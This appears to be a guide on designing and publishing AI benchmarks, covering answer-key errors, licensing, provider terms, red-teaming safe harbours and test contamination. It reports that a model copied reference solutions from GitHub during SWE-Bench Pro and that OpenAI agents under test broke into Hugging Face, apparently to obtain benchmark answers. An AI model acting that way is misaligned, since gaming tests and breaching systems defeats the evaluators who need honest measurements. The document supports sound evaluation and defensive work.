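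The cleanest remedy is to choose questions because they represent the task, regardless of how any particular model performs on them. If the set is then too easy, benchmark writers can filter it with several developers' models, say which ones they used, and leave those models out of the ranking. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks models, uses a gentler filter. It starts with the 70 research-level physics questions in CritPt v2 and drops the 30 that seven frontier models each solved in all five attempts. Because all seven had full marks on the dropped questions, removing them widens the gaps between the models' scores without changing their order.

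Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, had a much harsher filter. According to *The AI Benchmark That Stumps Every Model* (2026), the filter removed every question that any AI could get right. The models used for filtering scored low partly for this reason, so their scores are weak evidence of how far they were behind human experts. Later models' scores are easier to interpret, though the set may still be hardest for models that resemble the ones used for filtering.

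### How other projects recruit and review

BIG-bench accepted whole tasks from contributors and credited them as authors. Contributors chose what their tasks measured, which brought in unusual tests but made the collection laborious to run, because some tasks compared the probabilities of listed answers and others required the model to write an answer.

Humanity's Last Exam offered question writers both money and credit. Scale AI, a data company that organised the exam with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author. Nearly 1,000 experts from more than 500 institutions took part. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) lists the contributors by name after the organising team, while the version in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level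 academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), credits them as a consortium.

The prizes attracted specialists who would never have opened a pull request. But contributors needed questions that the models would get wrong, and a good model will reliably be marked wrong when the answer key is incorrect. A contributor who has made an honest mistake in the key will see every model "fail" and may conclude that the question is excellent. Reviewers could catch the mistake only by solving the problem themselves, and there may be few people in the world who could solve some of these questions quickly.

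Google DeepMind is now running a similar contest for easy questions. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the company launched its benchmark on 24 November alongside a three-week public hackathon with $50,000 in prizes for tasks that frontier models still fail. This is the closest current equivalent to OpenAI's 2023 call, though it offers cash instead of model access. Any test built from the entries will need the same care over selection.

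Every Terminal-Bench task comes with a reference solution and tests, so part of the review is mechanical. A reviewer can run the reference solution, which should pass the tests, and then run the tests on an untouched container, where they should fail. Someone who knows the subject still has to read the tests to judge the harder questions of whether they would accept a correct solution that the author didn't think of, and whether an agent could pass them by a shortcut.

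Experts curate and review every task in Terminal-Bench-Science, a related set of 70 research tasks, according to Artificial Analysis. An agent passes a task only if it passes every test, so one faulty test can make a task impossible. Curating and reviewing tasks this carefully keeps the sets small. GPT-6 Astra leads with 63% and the next two models are within five points of it, but with 70 tasks the margin of error is about ±11 points.

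Inspect Evals, the companion collection to the UK AI Security Institute's framework, mostly contains working versions of benchmarks that others have published. Abbas and colleagues, who maintained it, organised volunteers into five-week cohorts of five to ten engineers under a project manager. Each volunteer wrote a plan covering the scoring and checks, which the manager and another volunteer reviewed before coding started. The volunteers then tested each other's work in pairs. Maintainers read the run logs to check that a frontier model or a person could complete the items, since a broken tool can make every model look incompetent.

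New versions also had to match the published results to within 5%. They often missed, commonly because settings such as the temperature were unpublished. The check was also unreliable because, to save money, contributors often ran only a random 10% to 20% of the items, or as many as $100 would buy. With 100 items and a score near 50%, the standard error is about 5 points, so even a flawless copy would miss a 5-point target roughly 30% of the time. Reviewers therefore have good reason to read the logs after a miss, but little reason to reject the work because of it.

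By 2026 the collection had grown to more than 120 evals, and the maintainers could no longer look after them all in one package. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* gives two reasons. The evals needed conflicting versions of other software, and a thorough review of every submission put contributors off. Since 8 May 2026 the project has accepted no code for new evals. Contributors keep the code in their own public repositories and submit a short YAML file that points to one exact version of it.

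The review of that file is light. According to the Inspect Evals user guide, automatic checks confirm that the repository and the version exist and that the name isn't already taken. Anthropic's model Claude then checks that the code matches its description and doesn't do anything dangerous, such as steal passwords. A maintainer can overrule Claude, and a contributor can appeal. The project's advice on validity and scoring is now optional, and no step verifies that the reference answers are right. The register solves OpenAI's backlog problem largely by leaving that judgment to whoever uses the eval.

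In late 2026, the register is still a better place to submit a new eval than OpenAI's registry, which gets little maintenance. The rules for unpublished work are a little unclear, so it makes sense to open an issue and ask. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* states a preference for established benchmarks from well-known groups and says evals by individuals with no outside publication are generally not accepted, but the register doesn't enforce these preferences. The guide encourages the use of coding agents, provided a human reviews and tests the code and personally answers human reviewers' comments.

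A contributor should also write down things that seem too obvious to mention. *What Does an Evaluation License?* (2026), an audit of Inspect Evals, warns that working code doesn't necessarily let others check the claim based on it. They often also need to know unwritten rules, such as how to treat missing results. If 40 of 1,000 items crash, for example, counting them as failures instead of passes can lower the score by 4 points.

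### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of how models work through physics problems, needed questions with dependable answers and started from the 228 questions in Humanity's Last Exam on physics and related subjects. The researchers removed multiple-choice questions and those with images, which left 144. Further exclusions reduced the set to 99. They reviewed these closely and found 16 whose reference answers were wrong or physically impossible.

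That is 16%, with an interval of roughly 9% to 23%. The 99 questions were not a random sample of the exam, so the figure may not hold for other subjects or even for physics questions with images. A rate of 16% is still high for a benchmark written mostly by professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees.

The researchers also found questions with more than one defensible answer. One uses Basquin's law, which relates the stress on a material to the number of stress cycles it can bear before it breaks. To answer, the model has to assume a maximum number of cycles. The answer key uses ten million, but one million is equally standard, and a model that uses it is marked wrong. A second expert who solved the problem without seeing the key might well have caught this.

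If 16% of a test's answer keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 84%. As models improve, wrong keys account for a larger share of their lost marks. In February 2026 the best models still scored under 50% on the exam, so even at that error rate most of their lost marks would have come from real mistakes. For a model that scores 68%, wrong keys could account for half of the lost marks.

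Wrong keys can also change which model ranks higher. *HLE-Verified* (2026) points out that comparing models by their accuracy on the exam assumes that its errors are few and evenly spread. They may not be evenly spread. If a key repeats a common misconception, for example, a model that gives the misconception as its answer gains a mark and a model that answers correctly loses one. *HLE-Verified* is a checked and revised edition of the exam that records whether each item is correct, whether it has been revised and how much doubt remains, so testers can see whether a ranking changes when they leave out the doubtful items.

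The exam's makers have since produced their own smaller edition, HLE-Diamond, which has 1,000 refined questions split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. Artificial Analysis replaced the full exam with it in October 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% and GPT-6 Astra 64%. If the scores are treated as independent, the 4-point difference has an interval of just over ±4 points, so the lead is borderline. It comes entirely from the knowledge questions, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58% and GPT-6 Astra 50%, a wider gap than chance would usually produce on 500 questions. Both models scored 78% on reasoning.

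HLE-Diamond is smaller and more refined than the full exam, but it may still contain errors. The best test of its accuracy would be for outside experts to answer a random sample of its 1,000 questions without seeing the key, then publish how often they disagreed with it. Corrections also mean that new scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. To compare a model tested on HLE-Diamond with an older model tested on the full exam, someone has to run both on the same edition.

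## Licensing the code and data, and checking the terms of use

HLE-Verified corrects someone else's benchmark and publishes the new version, which normally requires the copyright holder's permission. A licence gives that permission to everyone in advance. It determines who may run, change and republish an eval, and has some bearing on who may train a model on it. If a dataset has no licence, people can read it online but have no clear right to copy it into their own test suite, and careful companies will avoid using it.

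Copyright covers the wording of a question but not the fact behind it, so anyone can write new questions about the same facts. A one-line puzzle may be too short to be protected, but a collection of a thousand puzzles probably has some protection.

A tester also needs the model provider's permission under its terms of use. These terms are a separate contract from the dataset's licence and can forbid a test that the licence allows.

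### The common licences

| Licence | Can others publish a changed version? | Can others use it commercially? | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Yes | Yes | Keep the copyright and licence notices |
| Apache 2.0 | Yes | Yes | Keep the notices and mark changed files |
| CC BY | Yes | Yes | Credit the author and note any changes |
| CC BY-NC | Yes | No | Credit the author |
| CC BY-ND | No | Yes | Credit the author |
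| CC BY-SA | Yes, under the same licence | Yes | Credit the author |
| GPL | Yes, under the GPL | Yes | Offer the source code with any program passed on |

The MIT License is the simplest. Its only condition is that users keep the copyright and licence notices, according to *MIT License*, a summary in a dataset of licence texts. OpenAI's HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, uses it, and so does the code of EleutherAI's harness, according to Ecosyste.ms. Apache 2.0 is similar but adds an explicit patent licence, which matters more for software than for test questions. Creative Commons (CC) licences suit text and images, and authors usually put their code under a software licence instead. AI Verify Foundation's *List of Datasets* gives Apache 2.0 as the licence for a BIG-bench task on analogies and CC BY 4.0 for AdvGLUE, which tests how well language models cope with text altered to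 mislead them.

Non-commercial (NC) licences cause trouble because "commercial" is hard to define. *llm-compression*, a set of texts for measuring how well language models compress data, is under CC BY-NC-SA 4.0. A university can use it without worry, but if a company runs it privately on a model it plans to sell, lawyers could disagree about whether that use is commercial, so a cautious company won't run it. An author who chooses NC to stop others from profiting may therefore lose the testers they most wanted.

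A no-derivatives (ND) licence is a poor choice for almost any benchmark. CC BY-ND lets users correct wrong answers in the key privately, but they can't share the corrected set or publish a translation. Being unable to share corrections is a serious drawback when error rates are like those in Humanity's Last Exam.

Copyleft licences such as the GPL let people change and republish a work only if they pass on the same freedoms. CC BY-SA, the share-alike licence, sets the same condition for text and data. The best-known copyleft benchmark is SWE-Bench Pro, whose makers hoped the licences would keep its tasks out of training data.

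Authors can license only what they own. COCO, a collection of labelled photographs, licenses its labels under CC BY 4.0, but its makers don't own the photographs. Its terms, which Scale AI reprints, require users to follow the rules of Flickr, the photo-sharing site, and to take full responsibility for the images. The same limit applies to coding benchmarks. *SWE-Nexus* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks built from public projects, warns that the code, the tests and the tasks derived from them stay under the original licences.

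A dataset's page may show the wrong licence or omit the licence text. HumanEval's page on Hugging Face had an MIT tag, which is probably right, but apparently no licence text when iamankit offered to add it in *Added license file based on tag*. According to slides from a Mozilla Foundation speaker series on the Data Provenance Initiative, a project that audits datasets, 65% of licences on Hugging Face were missing or incorrect. The slides are undated and the site may have improved, but it is still worth tracing a dataset back to its original source before building on it.

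### The contribution clause in OpenAI Evals

OpenAI's terms for contributors to its open-source registry are four sentences long. In 2023, OpenAI published them on its *Evals* page, below a temporary offer of GPT-4 access. In the later project description, OpenAI removed the offer but kept the terms almost word for word.

Under the first sentence, contributors agree to put their "evaluation logic and data under the same MIT license" as the rest of the repository. Anyone, including OpenAI's competitors, can then copy, alter or sell the eval. Contributors keep the copyright and can publish the same questions elsewhere on other terms, but they can't realistically withdraw permission from people who already have a copy. They also can't share the scoring method while keeping the questions restricted.

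The second sentence requires "adequate rights" to the data, which OpenAI doesn't define. People who wrote their own questions will usually have those rights unless their employer owns the work, but someone who copied questions from a paid exam won't. A passage under a non-commercial or share-alike licence is also a problem, because the contributor can't release it under MIT without dropping conditions set by the copyright holder.

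In the third sentence, OpenAI reserves the right to use the data in "future service improvements". OpenAI doesn't mention training, but the phrase is broad enough to include it. This probably adds little to what OpenAI could already do under the permissive MIT licence, but it gives contributors fair warning. By contrast, in the May 2025 version of its Services Agreement, OpenAI promises business customers not to use their content to develop or improve its services unless they explicitly agree. That promise covers a company that sends private questions through the API, but not a volunteer who submits the same questions in a pull request.

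Contributors who want OpenAI to fix a failure might welcome training on their examples, but the registry is the wrong place for a lasting test of OpenAI's models.

The last sentence applies OpenAI's usage policies to contributions. This makes little difference to logic puzzles, but it could rule out an eval that tests whether the model refuses requests for dangerous instructions.

The registry's contents may not all be under MIT. Ecosyste.ms lists the licence of the Evals repository as "other", but lists simple-evals, a separate OpenAI repository, as MIT. Cataloguing software generally uses "other" when a licence file differs from the standard text, for example because it names datasets under different terms. The registry includes small subsets of CoQA, a question-answering dataset by Stanford researchers, and OpenAI can't relicense other people's data by hosting it. Anyone reusing an eval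 should first read the whole licence file, then the terms of the original dataset.

### Can a licence keep test data out of training?

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, tried to use the law to prevent contamination. Their benchmark asks an agent to make a change to a real software project and marks the result with hidden tests. It has 1,865 tasks in three parts:

| Part | Tasks | Source | Access |
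|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 copyleft projects | Open to everyone |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 copyleft projects | Private, for later checks |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 codebases from start-ups | Private, with published scores |

For the first two parts, Deng and colleagues chose only projects under the GPL and similar licences, which they expected to create "legal barriers" to commercial training. The held-out part also relies on the licences to deter training. Its tasks are secret, but a model could have seen the code and the fixes in the openly distributed projects they come from.

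A company that distributes a program built on GPL code has to offer its own source code under the GPL. A court might decide that a model trained on GPL code counts as built on it, and the developer might then have to publish the model or withdraw it. A cautious developer would therefore leave GPL code out of the training data.

Each step is open to doubt. The GPL lets anyone copy and study the code, and it doesn't ban training. Its main conditions apply only when someone distributes the result, and a company that only runs a model on its own servers may not be distributing anything. The AGPL extends some of these conditions to software that people use over a network. Copyright exceptions could also make the licence irrelevant. If training counts as fair use under US law, the developer doesn't need a licence. European Union law has an exception for text and data mining that lets copyright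 holders opt out of commercial uses, but a GPL notice isn't obviously an opt-out.

Enforcement is weak even if the law favors the benchmark. Scale AI, which made SWE-Bench Pro, doesn't own the projects' code, so the programmers who wrote it would have to sue. They would first have to discover that an AI developer had trained on it, usually without seeing the training data.

Deng and colleagues argued from the licences and did not measure what models had memorised. Their scores don't establish whether models had memorised the public tasks either. GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks, or 25.9% with a cost limit of $2, and 15.7% of the commercial ones. Contamination of the public tasks could produce this gap, but so could harder code in the commercial ones, which is the explanation Deng and colleagues give.

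There is good evidence that models memorise fixes from permissively licensed projects. OpenAI tested frontier models on SWE-bench Verified, an older set of 500 coding tasks taken mostly from such projects. According to *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), every model could reproduce the reference fix, or exact details of the problem, for some of the tasks. The deterrent effect of copyleft licences is only a plausible guess, which someone could test by running the same probe on GPL projects of similar age and popularity and comparing the rates.

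A licence also doesn't stop a model from looking up the answer during the test. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report that one frontier model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it had solved. When the researchers blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. They now cut off the agent's network access to everything except the model itself and remove each project's later history from the container. These measures stopped the lookups, but they don't help if the model already learned the fix in training.

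Licences keep data out of training when a developer chooses to respect them. *The Common Pile v0.1* describes an 8-terabyte corpus of openly licensed and public-domain text for training language models, built in a project led by EleutherAI. The Decoder reported that the team accepted material under MIT, CC BY and the share-alike licence CC BY-SA, and left out anything with a non-commercial or no-derivatives condition. A non-commercial licence would therefore have kept a benchmark out of this corpus. The questions could still have got in if somebody had copied them to another site under a more open licence, a practice known as licence laundering. Frontier developers generally don't limit themselves to openly licensed text, so a benchmark author worried about those developers' models should rely on keeping some items secret.

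### What the model provider allows

Model providers generally don't ban testing. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) offer preview and early-access services for "testing and evaluation", but don't promise that they will work or stay available. Problems come from more general rules that weren't written with evaluators in mind.

OpenAI's Services Agreement prohibits customers from reverse engineering the service, bypassing its safety measures or getting around its rate limits. A test of factual knowledge breaks none of these rules, but a test of whether prompts can defeat a model's safeguards almost certainly breaks the rule against bypassing safety measures. OpenAI can suspend a customer's access if it decides that the customer has violated the agreement.

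Whether a test is allowed also depends on how the tester reaches the model. OpenAI's education terms prohibit users from extracting output "automatically or programmatically", so a script that feeds a thousand questions into the chat page would break the rules, while sending the same questions through the API is ordinary use.

Under OpenAI's Services Agreement, customers own the output, which helps anyone who wants to publish run logs. But they may not use the output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's, except in certain permitted cases. OpenAI (2023) listed one exception in its older business terms, for models that mainly classify or organise data. A small grading model trained on GPT's marks might well have qualified. Logs from coding tests need an extra check, because OpenAI warns that generated code may be subject to other people's licences. For example, if an agent has copied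 a fix from a GPL project, the published log contains GPL code.

Under the agreement, neither side may put the other's name on its website without written permission. Read literally, this covers any customer who lists OpenAI on a leaderboard, which seems absurd. People publish such leaderboards all the time, so OpenAI presumably doesn't enforce the clause that way. Still, testers with unflattering results have to depend on the company's restraint, which is uncomfortable.

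Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. The rules differed so much that the same study could be acceptable at one company and forbidden at another. Anthropic, for example, barred customers from building or supporting systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. It is unclear whether that ban covers an eval of how well Claude reads emotions. OpenAI required its own approval for national-security uses, but the researchers found no link for requesting it. Google had several overlapping policies, and it was difficult to work out which one applied.

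Davidson and colleagues read the terms but did not interview researchers or measure enforcement, so they can show where the terms are unclear but not how often that stops a study. They propose a standard "Research Use" addendum that would permit genuine research with ethical oversight. Until something like it exists, a tester who is unsure whether the terms allow an eval should save a dated copy of them and ask the provider in writing before starting.

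Testing an open-weight model on one's own computer removes the risk of suspension but not every restriction. Meta's licence for Llama 2, for instance, ended a user's rights if they used the model's output in intellectual property litigation.

### Safe harbours for good-faith research

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who break a rule for a good reason and follow agreed conditions. Software companies have long offered one to security researchers who look for vulnerabilities in their products. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed extending this protection to people who test AI models for any behaviour that a usage policy forbids.

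Researchers who reviewed seven developers knew of other researchers who had lost accounts at four of them: OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to protect the people involved, so outsiders can't judge those cases. They describe one case, in which an artist showed that Midjourney's image generator could reproduce copyrighted work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without explanation, and the artist lost hundreds of dollars in subscription fees.

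Under the legal part of the proposal, a company promises not to sue good-faith researchers under US computer-misuse and copyright law, and waives the terms of use that would forbid their work. Under the technical part, it promises to try not to suspend their accounts, to offer a transparent appeal and to restore access after a mistaken suspension. Researchers must report flaws promptly, avoid harming users and keep sensitive details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

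Criminals might claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection depends on conduct, which a court or reviewer can examine afterwards. That is a reasonable answer for legal protection but less convincing for accounts, because a company has to decide whether to block suspicious prompts as they arrive. For accounts, they suggest letting universities or nonprofits vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for their use of the model. Vetting would work better in real time, but it would exclude people without the right connections, which is one of the complaints about existing access programmes.

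The value of a safe harbour also depends heavily on who decides what counts as good faith. Meta and Anthropic had safe harbours for security research in 2024, but kept "sole discretion" over whether researchers had acted in good faith. This gives researchers little protection, because the company can withdraw its promise whenever it dislikes a finding. No company can protect researchers from criminal charges either, since prosecutors decide whether to bring them.

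OpenAI acted first, extending its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal, though Longpre and colleagues still found the scope ambiguous. HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes for outsiders to report security flaws, launched a standard AI safe harbour on 20 January 2026. A company that adopts its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* exempts good-faith research from conflicting terms of use and promises not to sue, even if the researcher bypassed technical protections.

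This is close to the legal half of the 2024 proposal, but it has gaps. It covers research reported to the company while the programme is active, so a benchmark paper that goes straight to publication might fall outside it. It contains no explicit promise about account suspensions or appeals. It also applies only to the adopting company's own systems, and each programme can choose whether to adopt it.

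CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reported at the framework's launch that OpenAI and Anthropic generally kept tighter control of their own programmes. OpenAI chose outside testers through an application process, and some worked as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic asked researchers to do only what was needed to prove a vulnerability and to coordinate with the company before disclosing it. Those terms suit a researcher reporting a single bug better than one measuring how often a safeguard fails over thousands of attempts.

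Governments had done less. In 2022 the US Justice Department announced it would not prosecute good-faith security research. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". A test for racial bias, for example, isn't obviously a security test. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop where speakers had already asked lawmakers to cover bias and harmful output explicitly.

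### A worked choice for one dataset

Suppose a group of hospital pharmacists has written 600 questions about medicine labels. They want everyone to be able to use 400 and plan to keep 200 private. Of the public questions, 50 quote passages from a collection under CC BY-NC-SA and 30 depend on photographs that drug companies own. One licence can't cover all of this, so the group divides the material:

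| Part | Terms | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring code | MIT | Any framework can include it |
| 320 original public questions | CC BY 4.0 | Companies can use them, and others can publish corrections |
| 50 questions with quoted passages | CC BY-NC-SA 4.0, in a separate folder | The group can't remove the conditions on the passages |
| 30 questions about photographs | CC BY 4.0 for the text only | The group needs the owners' permission to include the photographs |
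| 200 private questions | No public licence | Anyone who needs them signs an agreement |

Licensing the parts of a project separately is normal. Learning Commons' *Licenses* page for a set of educational evaluators lists MIT for the code, CC BY 4.0 for the prompts and settings, and CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 for a collection of annotated texts. Having a licence file in each folder is important because people who download only the data may never see a notice at the top of the repository.

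CC BY is a better choice than an NC licence for the pharmacists' 320 original questions. An NC licence could keep them out of carefully filtered collections like the Common Pile, but it might also discourage medical software companies, whose products most need the test, from using them. The private 200 give better protection against training, provided the group never posts them with the rest.

If the group also wants to contribute to OpenAI's registry, it can offer the 320 questions it owns, because it can also license them under MIT. The 50 with borrowed passages can't go in, and the 30 with photographs would be useless without their photographs. Licensing is easier with the Inspect Evals register, because its entry only points to the group's own repository, where each folder keeps its own licence.

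Every pharmacist should agree to these terms in writing before the group adds the first question to the set. The group can't withdraw a CC licence from people who already have the material, and changing the terms for future versions would need the consent of everyone whose work is in the set. The agreement should also cover which questions are private, who may see them, and whether the group will release them under CC BY once it stops using them for testing.

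## Deciding which test items to publish and which to withhold

The pharmacists in the last example planned to publish 400 of their 600 questions and keep 200 private. Publishing all 600 would make the questions easy to check and reuse, but they could end up in models' training data. If none were published, readers would have to trust the scores without seeing any of the questions.

It makes sense to decide which items to publish before the first upload, because nobody can take back a public item. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of multilingual grammar and translation, points out that testers can sometimes detect contamination afterwards, but they can't undo it. If in doubt, withholding an item is safer, since its author can still publish it later.

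### How models come to know the answers

The most direct sign of a leak is a model writing out test questions that nobody gave it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for this in four open base models, which are trained on large amounts of text but not to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Base models naturally continue with more questions in the same format. The researchers counted a test item as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any options or context, and the reference answer, none of which were in its input.

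Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96% of HumanEval's programming problems in this way, compared with 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. After answering one problem, ERNIE continued with the next four in order and copied a misspelling ("examble") from the original. The order suggests that ERNIE's training data included the test file itself, not just web pages about some of the problems.

The researchers then recalculated the scores with every leaked item marked wrong. Across 20 benchmarks, ERNIE fell from the highest average of the four models, 85.2, to the lowest, 68.6. Its worst results were on these three:

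| Benchmark | Items ERNIE wrote out | Original score | Score with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96% | 100 | 4 |
| OpenBookQA | 85% | 99 | 14 |
| GSM8K | 80% | 91 | 17 |

The last column does not measure ERNIE's true ability, because a competent model would have solved many of these items without having seen them. The count of leaked items, however, is probably too low, because one changed word prevents an exact match. HumanEval+ reuses HumanEval's problems with more thorough tests, yet ERNIE matched only 6% of it, presumably because the reference code differs slightly. A model may also have learned from a test without reciting any of it.

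Models can also learn a test's hidden rules. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 asks an agent to harmonise a tune in the style of a Bach chorale. The hidden tests check the range of each of the four voices, but the instructions don't mention ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from Moonshot AI, to list the task's instructions, it included all four ranges. During ordinary work, it stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the older Kimi K3. Another language model judged which statements counted, and a model that knows music could guess some vocal ranges, so a single case proves little. Schaeffer and Räuker, whose audit the researchers were repeating, had stronger evidence. When they edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, Kimi kept following the old rule.

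OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a more active probe. GPT-5 received a coding task, its reference fix and its tests, and had 15 turns to elicit what another model had memorised. A judge model then checked that GPT-5 hadn't disclosed too much. Gemini 3 Flash Preview reproduced details of the description and the fix when given only a task's ID. OpenAI found fewer and milder cases on SWE-Bench Pro. This is consistent with the hope that copyleft licences deter training, but tasks that are newer and less discussed online could produce the same result. The probe requires the answers, so outsiders can run it only on a public benchmark.

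Simple text searches also find leaks, but the results can be hard to interpret. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy (2026) checked 513 MMLU questions and classed 13.8% as contaminated. The rate was highest in philosophy, at 66.7%, but that figure may depend on very few questions because the sample covers 57 subjects, with an average of about nine questions per subject.

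An agent with web access can look up published answers without having memorised them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on medical questions, which exam-preparation sites copy widely, in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 sampled questions from the MedQA benchmark. On most of the benchmarks, the researchers' main test agent answered correctly more than 95% of the time once it had found such a page.

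Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks during search inflate scores by up to 4%. They compared questions with and without a leak and assumed that both groups were equally hard, which is doubtful. On MedQA, the agent scored 88% when its searches turned up sites associated with benchmarks and 93% when they didn't. The agent probably searched longer on hard questions and so came across more of these sites. If so, the comparison understates how much a leak helps.

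### Protections and how they fail

A canary string is a long random marker that an author puts in every test file and nowhere else. Developers can search their training data for it and discard any document that contains it. Testers can give a finished model the first half of the string and see whether it supplies the rest. BIG-bench's organisers put a canary in their task files.

Canaries protect only copies of the dataset that still contain them, and only if developers filter those copies out of their training data. Someone who pastes three questions into a forum post will leave out the string. Testing whether a model can recall the string can also mislead, because the model may have learned it from a web page about canaries, or may have trained on the test file without memorising it. Still, adding a canary takes a minute, so there is little reason to publish a dataset without one.

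Another option is to publish the test as an encrypted file with the password next to it. Software that collects web text for training won't normally decrypt the file, so this prevents accidental leaks. OpenAI recommends password protection for benchmarks. Encryption won't stop a developer who wants the answers or an agent that can read the password and run code, and somebody may eventually post a decrypted copy.

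Encrypting only the answers gives less protection, because a developer can have a strong model solve the visible questions and then train on its solutions. Some authors might prefer to publish a hash of each answer, a fixed-length code calculated from the text, which lets people check an answer without seeing the answer key. But short answers are easy to recover from their hashes. For the animal puzzles, anyone could hash a list of animal names until one matched.

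*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) calls for releasing datasets in a form that testers can use but models can't learn from. This might prevent accidental training on test items, but it probably wouldn't stop a determined developer, who could save whatever the model reads during a test and convert it into ordinary text for training.

With a gated download, users have to log in and accept conditions before they get the files, and the owner may approve each request. This keeps out crawlers and gives the owner a list of everyone who has the data. It doesn't control what those people do next, and one careless upload to a public repository undoes the protection. A gate can also fail if someone breaches the host. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently to steal a benchmark's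 answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) later found that many of the agents already had the answers and were trying to satisfy a grading rule that didn't apply.

Benchmark developers can also replace items before models have had time to learn them, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that they often do. However, they must keep writing new items, and each edition may be easier or harder than the last. When Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience, its test of knowledge and hallucination, models scored 2 points lower on average, but the median drop was only 0.6 points, so a few models must have dropped much further than the rest. Those models may have learned the old public questions, which the firm removed. But the firm also removed questions that were too easy and corrected faulty ones, so the drop could have other causes. Keeping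 some old private items in the new edition helps to separate these causes.

A private split keeps part of the test off the web, but questions sent to a hosted model can still end up in the developer's logs, though the answers can stay on the tester's machine. Some developers will agree not to store customers' prompts, and a tester with a private split should ask for this.

Open-weight models give the tester more control. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on another company's servers for data security. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, that host's error rate was so high that the institute used a random sample of 100 of the main set's 290 problems, which made the score less precise.

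Developers who can submit unlimited models for scoring can learn from private items without seeing them. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a model, each with a true success rate of 70%, to a private test of 200 items. The standard error of each score is 3.2 percentage points. If the errors are unrelated, the highest of the 20 scores will be about 76% on average, and the developer can announce that one. Any private test with a public leaderboard has this weakness unless the host limits submissions.

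### A leak test with two splits

An author can also use a private split to check the public one. If a model gets 80% of 500 public items right and 72% of 500 private ones, the gap is 8 points, with a standard error of √(0.80×0.20/500 + 0.72×0.28/500), or about 2.7 points. The 95% interval is about 3 to 13 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

A higher score on the published items than on the withheld ones suggests contamination only if the two sets are equally hard. An author may well have published the easier questions because they make better examples, and then a model that had never seen any of the questions would show the same gap. The gap between scores on SWE-Bench Pro's public and commercial tasks is ambiguous for this reason.

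The best solution is to assign items to the two splits at random before publishing any. Any difference in difficulty is then due to chance, which the interval already covers. Closely related questions should go in the same split, or a model could learn a private item from a similar public one. The author should again count these groups instead of single items.

If the author didn't split the items at random, an older model can provide a baseline. Suppose a model that finished training before the items appeared scores 60% on the public split and 53% on the private one. It can't have trained on the items, so its 7-point gap suggests that the public ones are easier. That leaves only 1 point of the newer model's gap to explain, with a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Artificial Analysis instead adjusts the public subset of AA-Omniscience so that models perform about the same on it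 as on the private set. If a gap appeared later, it could mean that a model had trained on the public items.

This kind of test detects only heavy contamination. Suppose a model would get 72% of the public items right without help, and it has memorised a random share m of them. Its public score will be 72% + m × 28%, so it would have to memorise about 29% of the items to reach 80%. Memorising 5% would raise its score by only 1.4 points, which is too little to detect with 500 items in each split.

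*GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, ran a similar check on 47 model configurations. The ability estimates from the public and private items were nearly identical (correlation about 0.97), and no model did suspiciously well on the public items. This is reassuring, though a leak that helped every model equally could go unnoticed because the public items would only look easier. By contrast, *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* cites a study in which some models' accuracy fell by up to 13% on a private imitation of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. That comparison is fair only if the imitation is no harder than the original.

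### The move towards private data

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 5 of its Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations into one score. For the first time, most of the index's weight (60%) comes from evaluations with private test sets or held-out answers. That 60% consists of AA-Briefcase, FrontierCode and AA-Omniscience at 15% each, the hard subset of CritPt at 10% and AutomationBench-AA at 5%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

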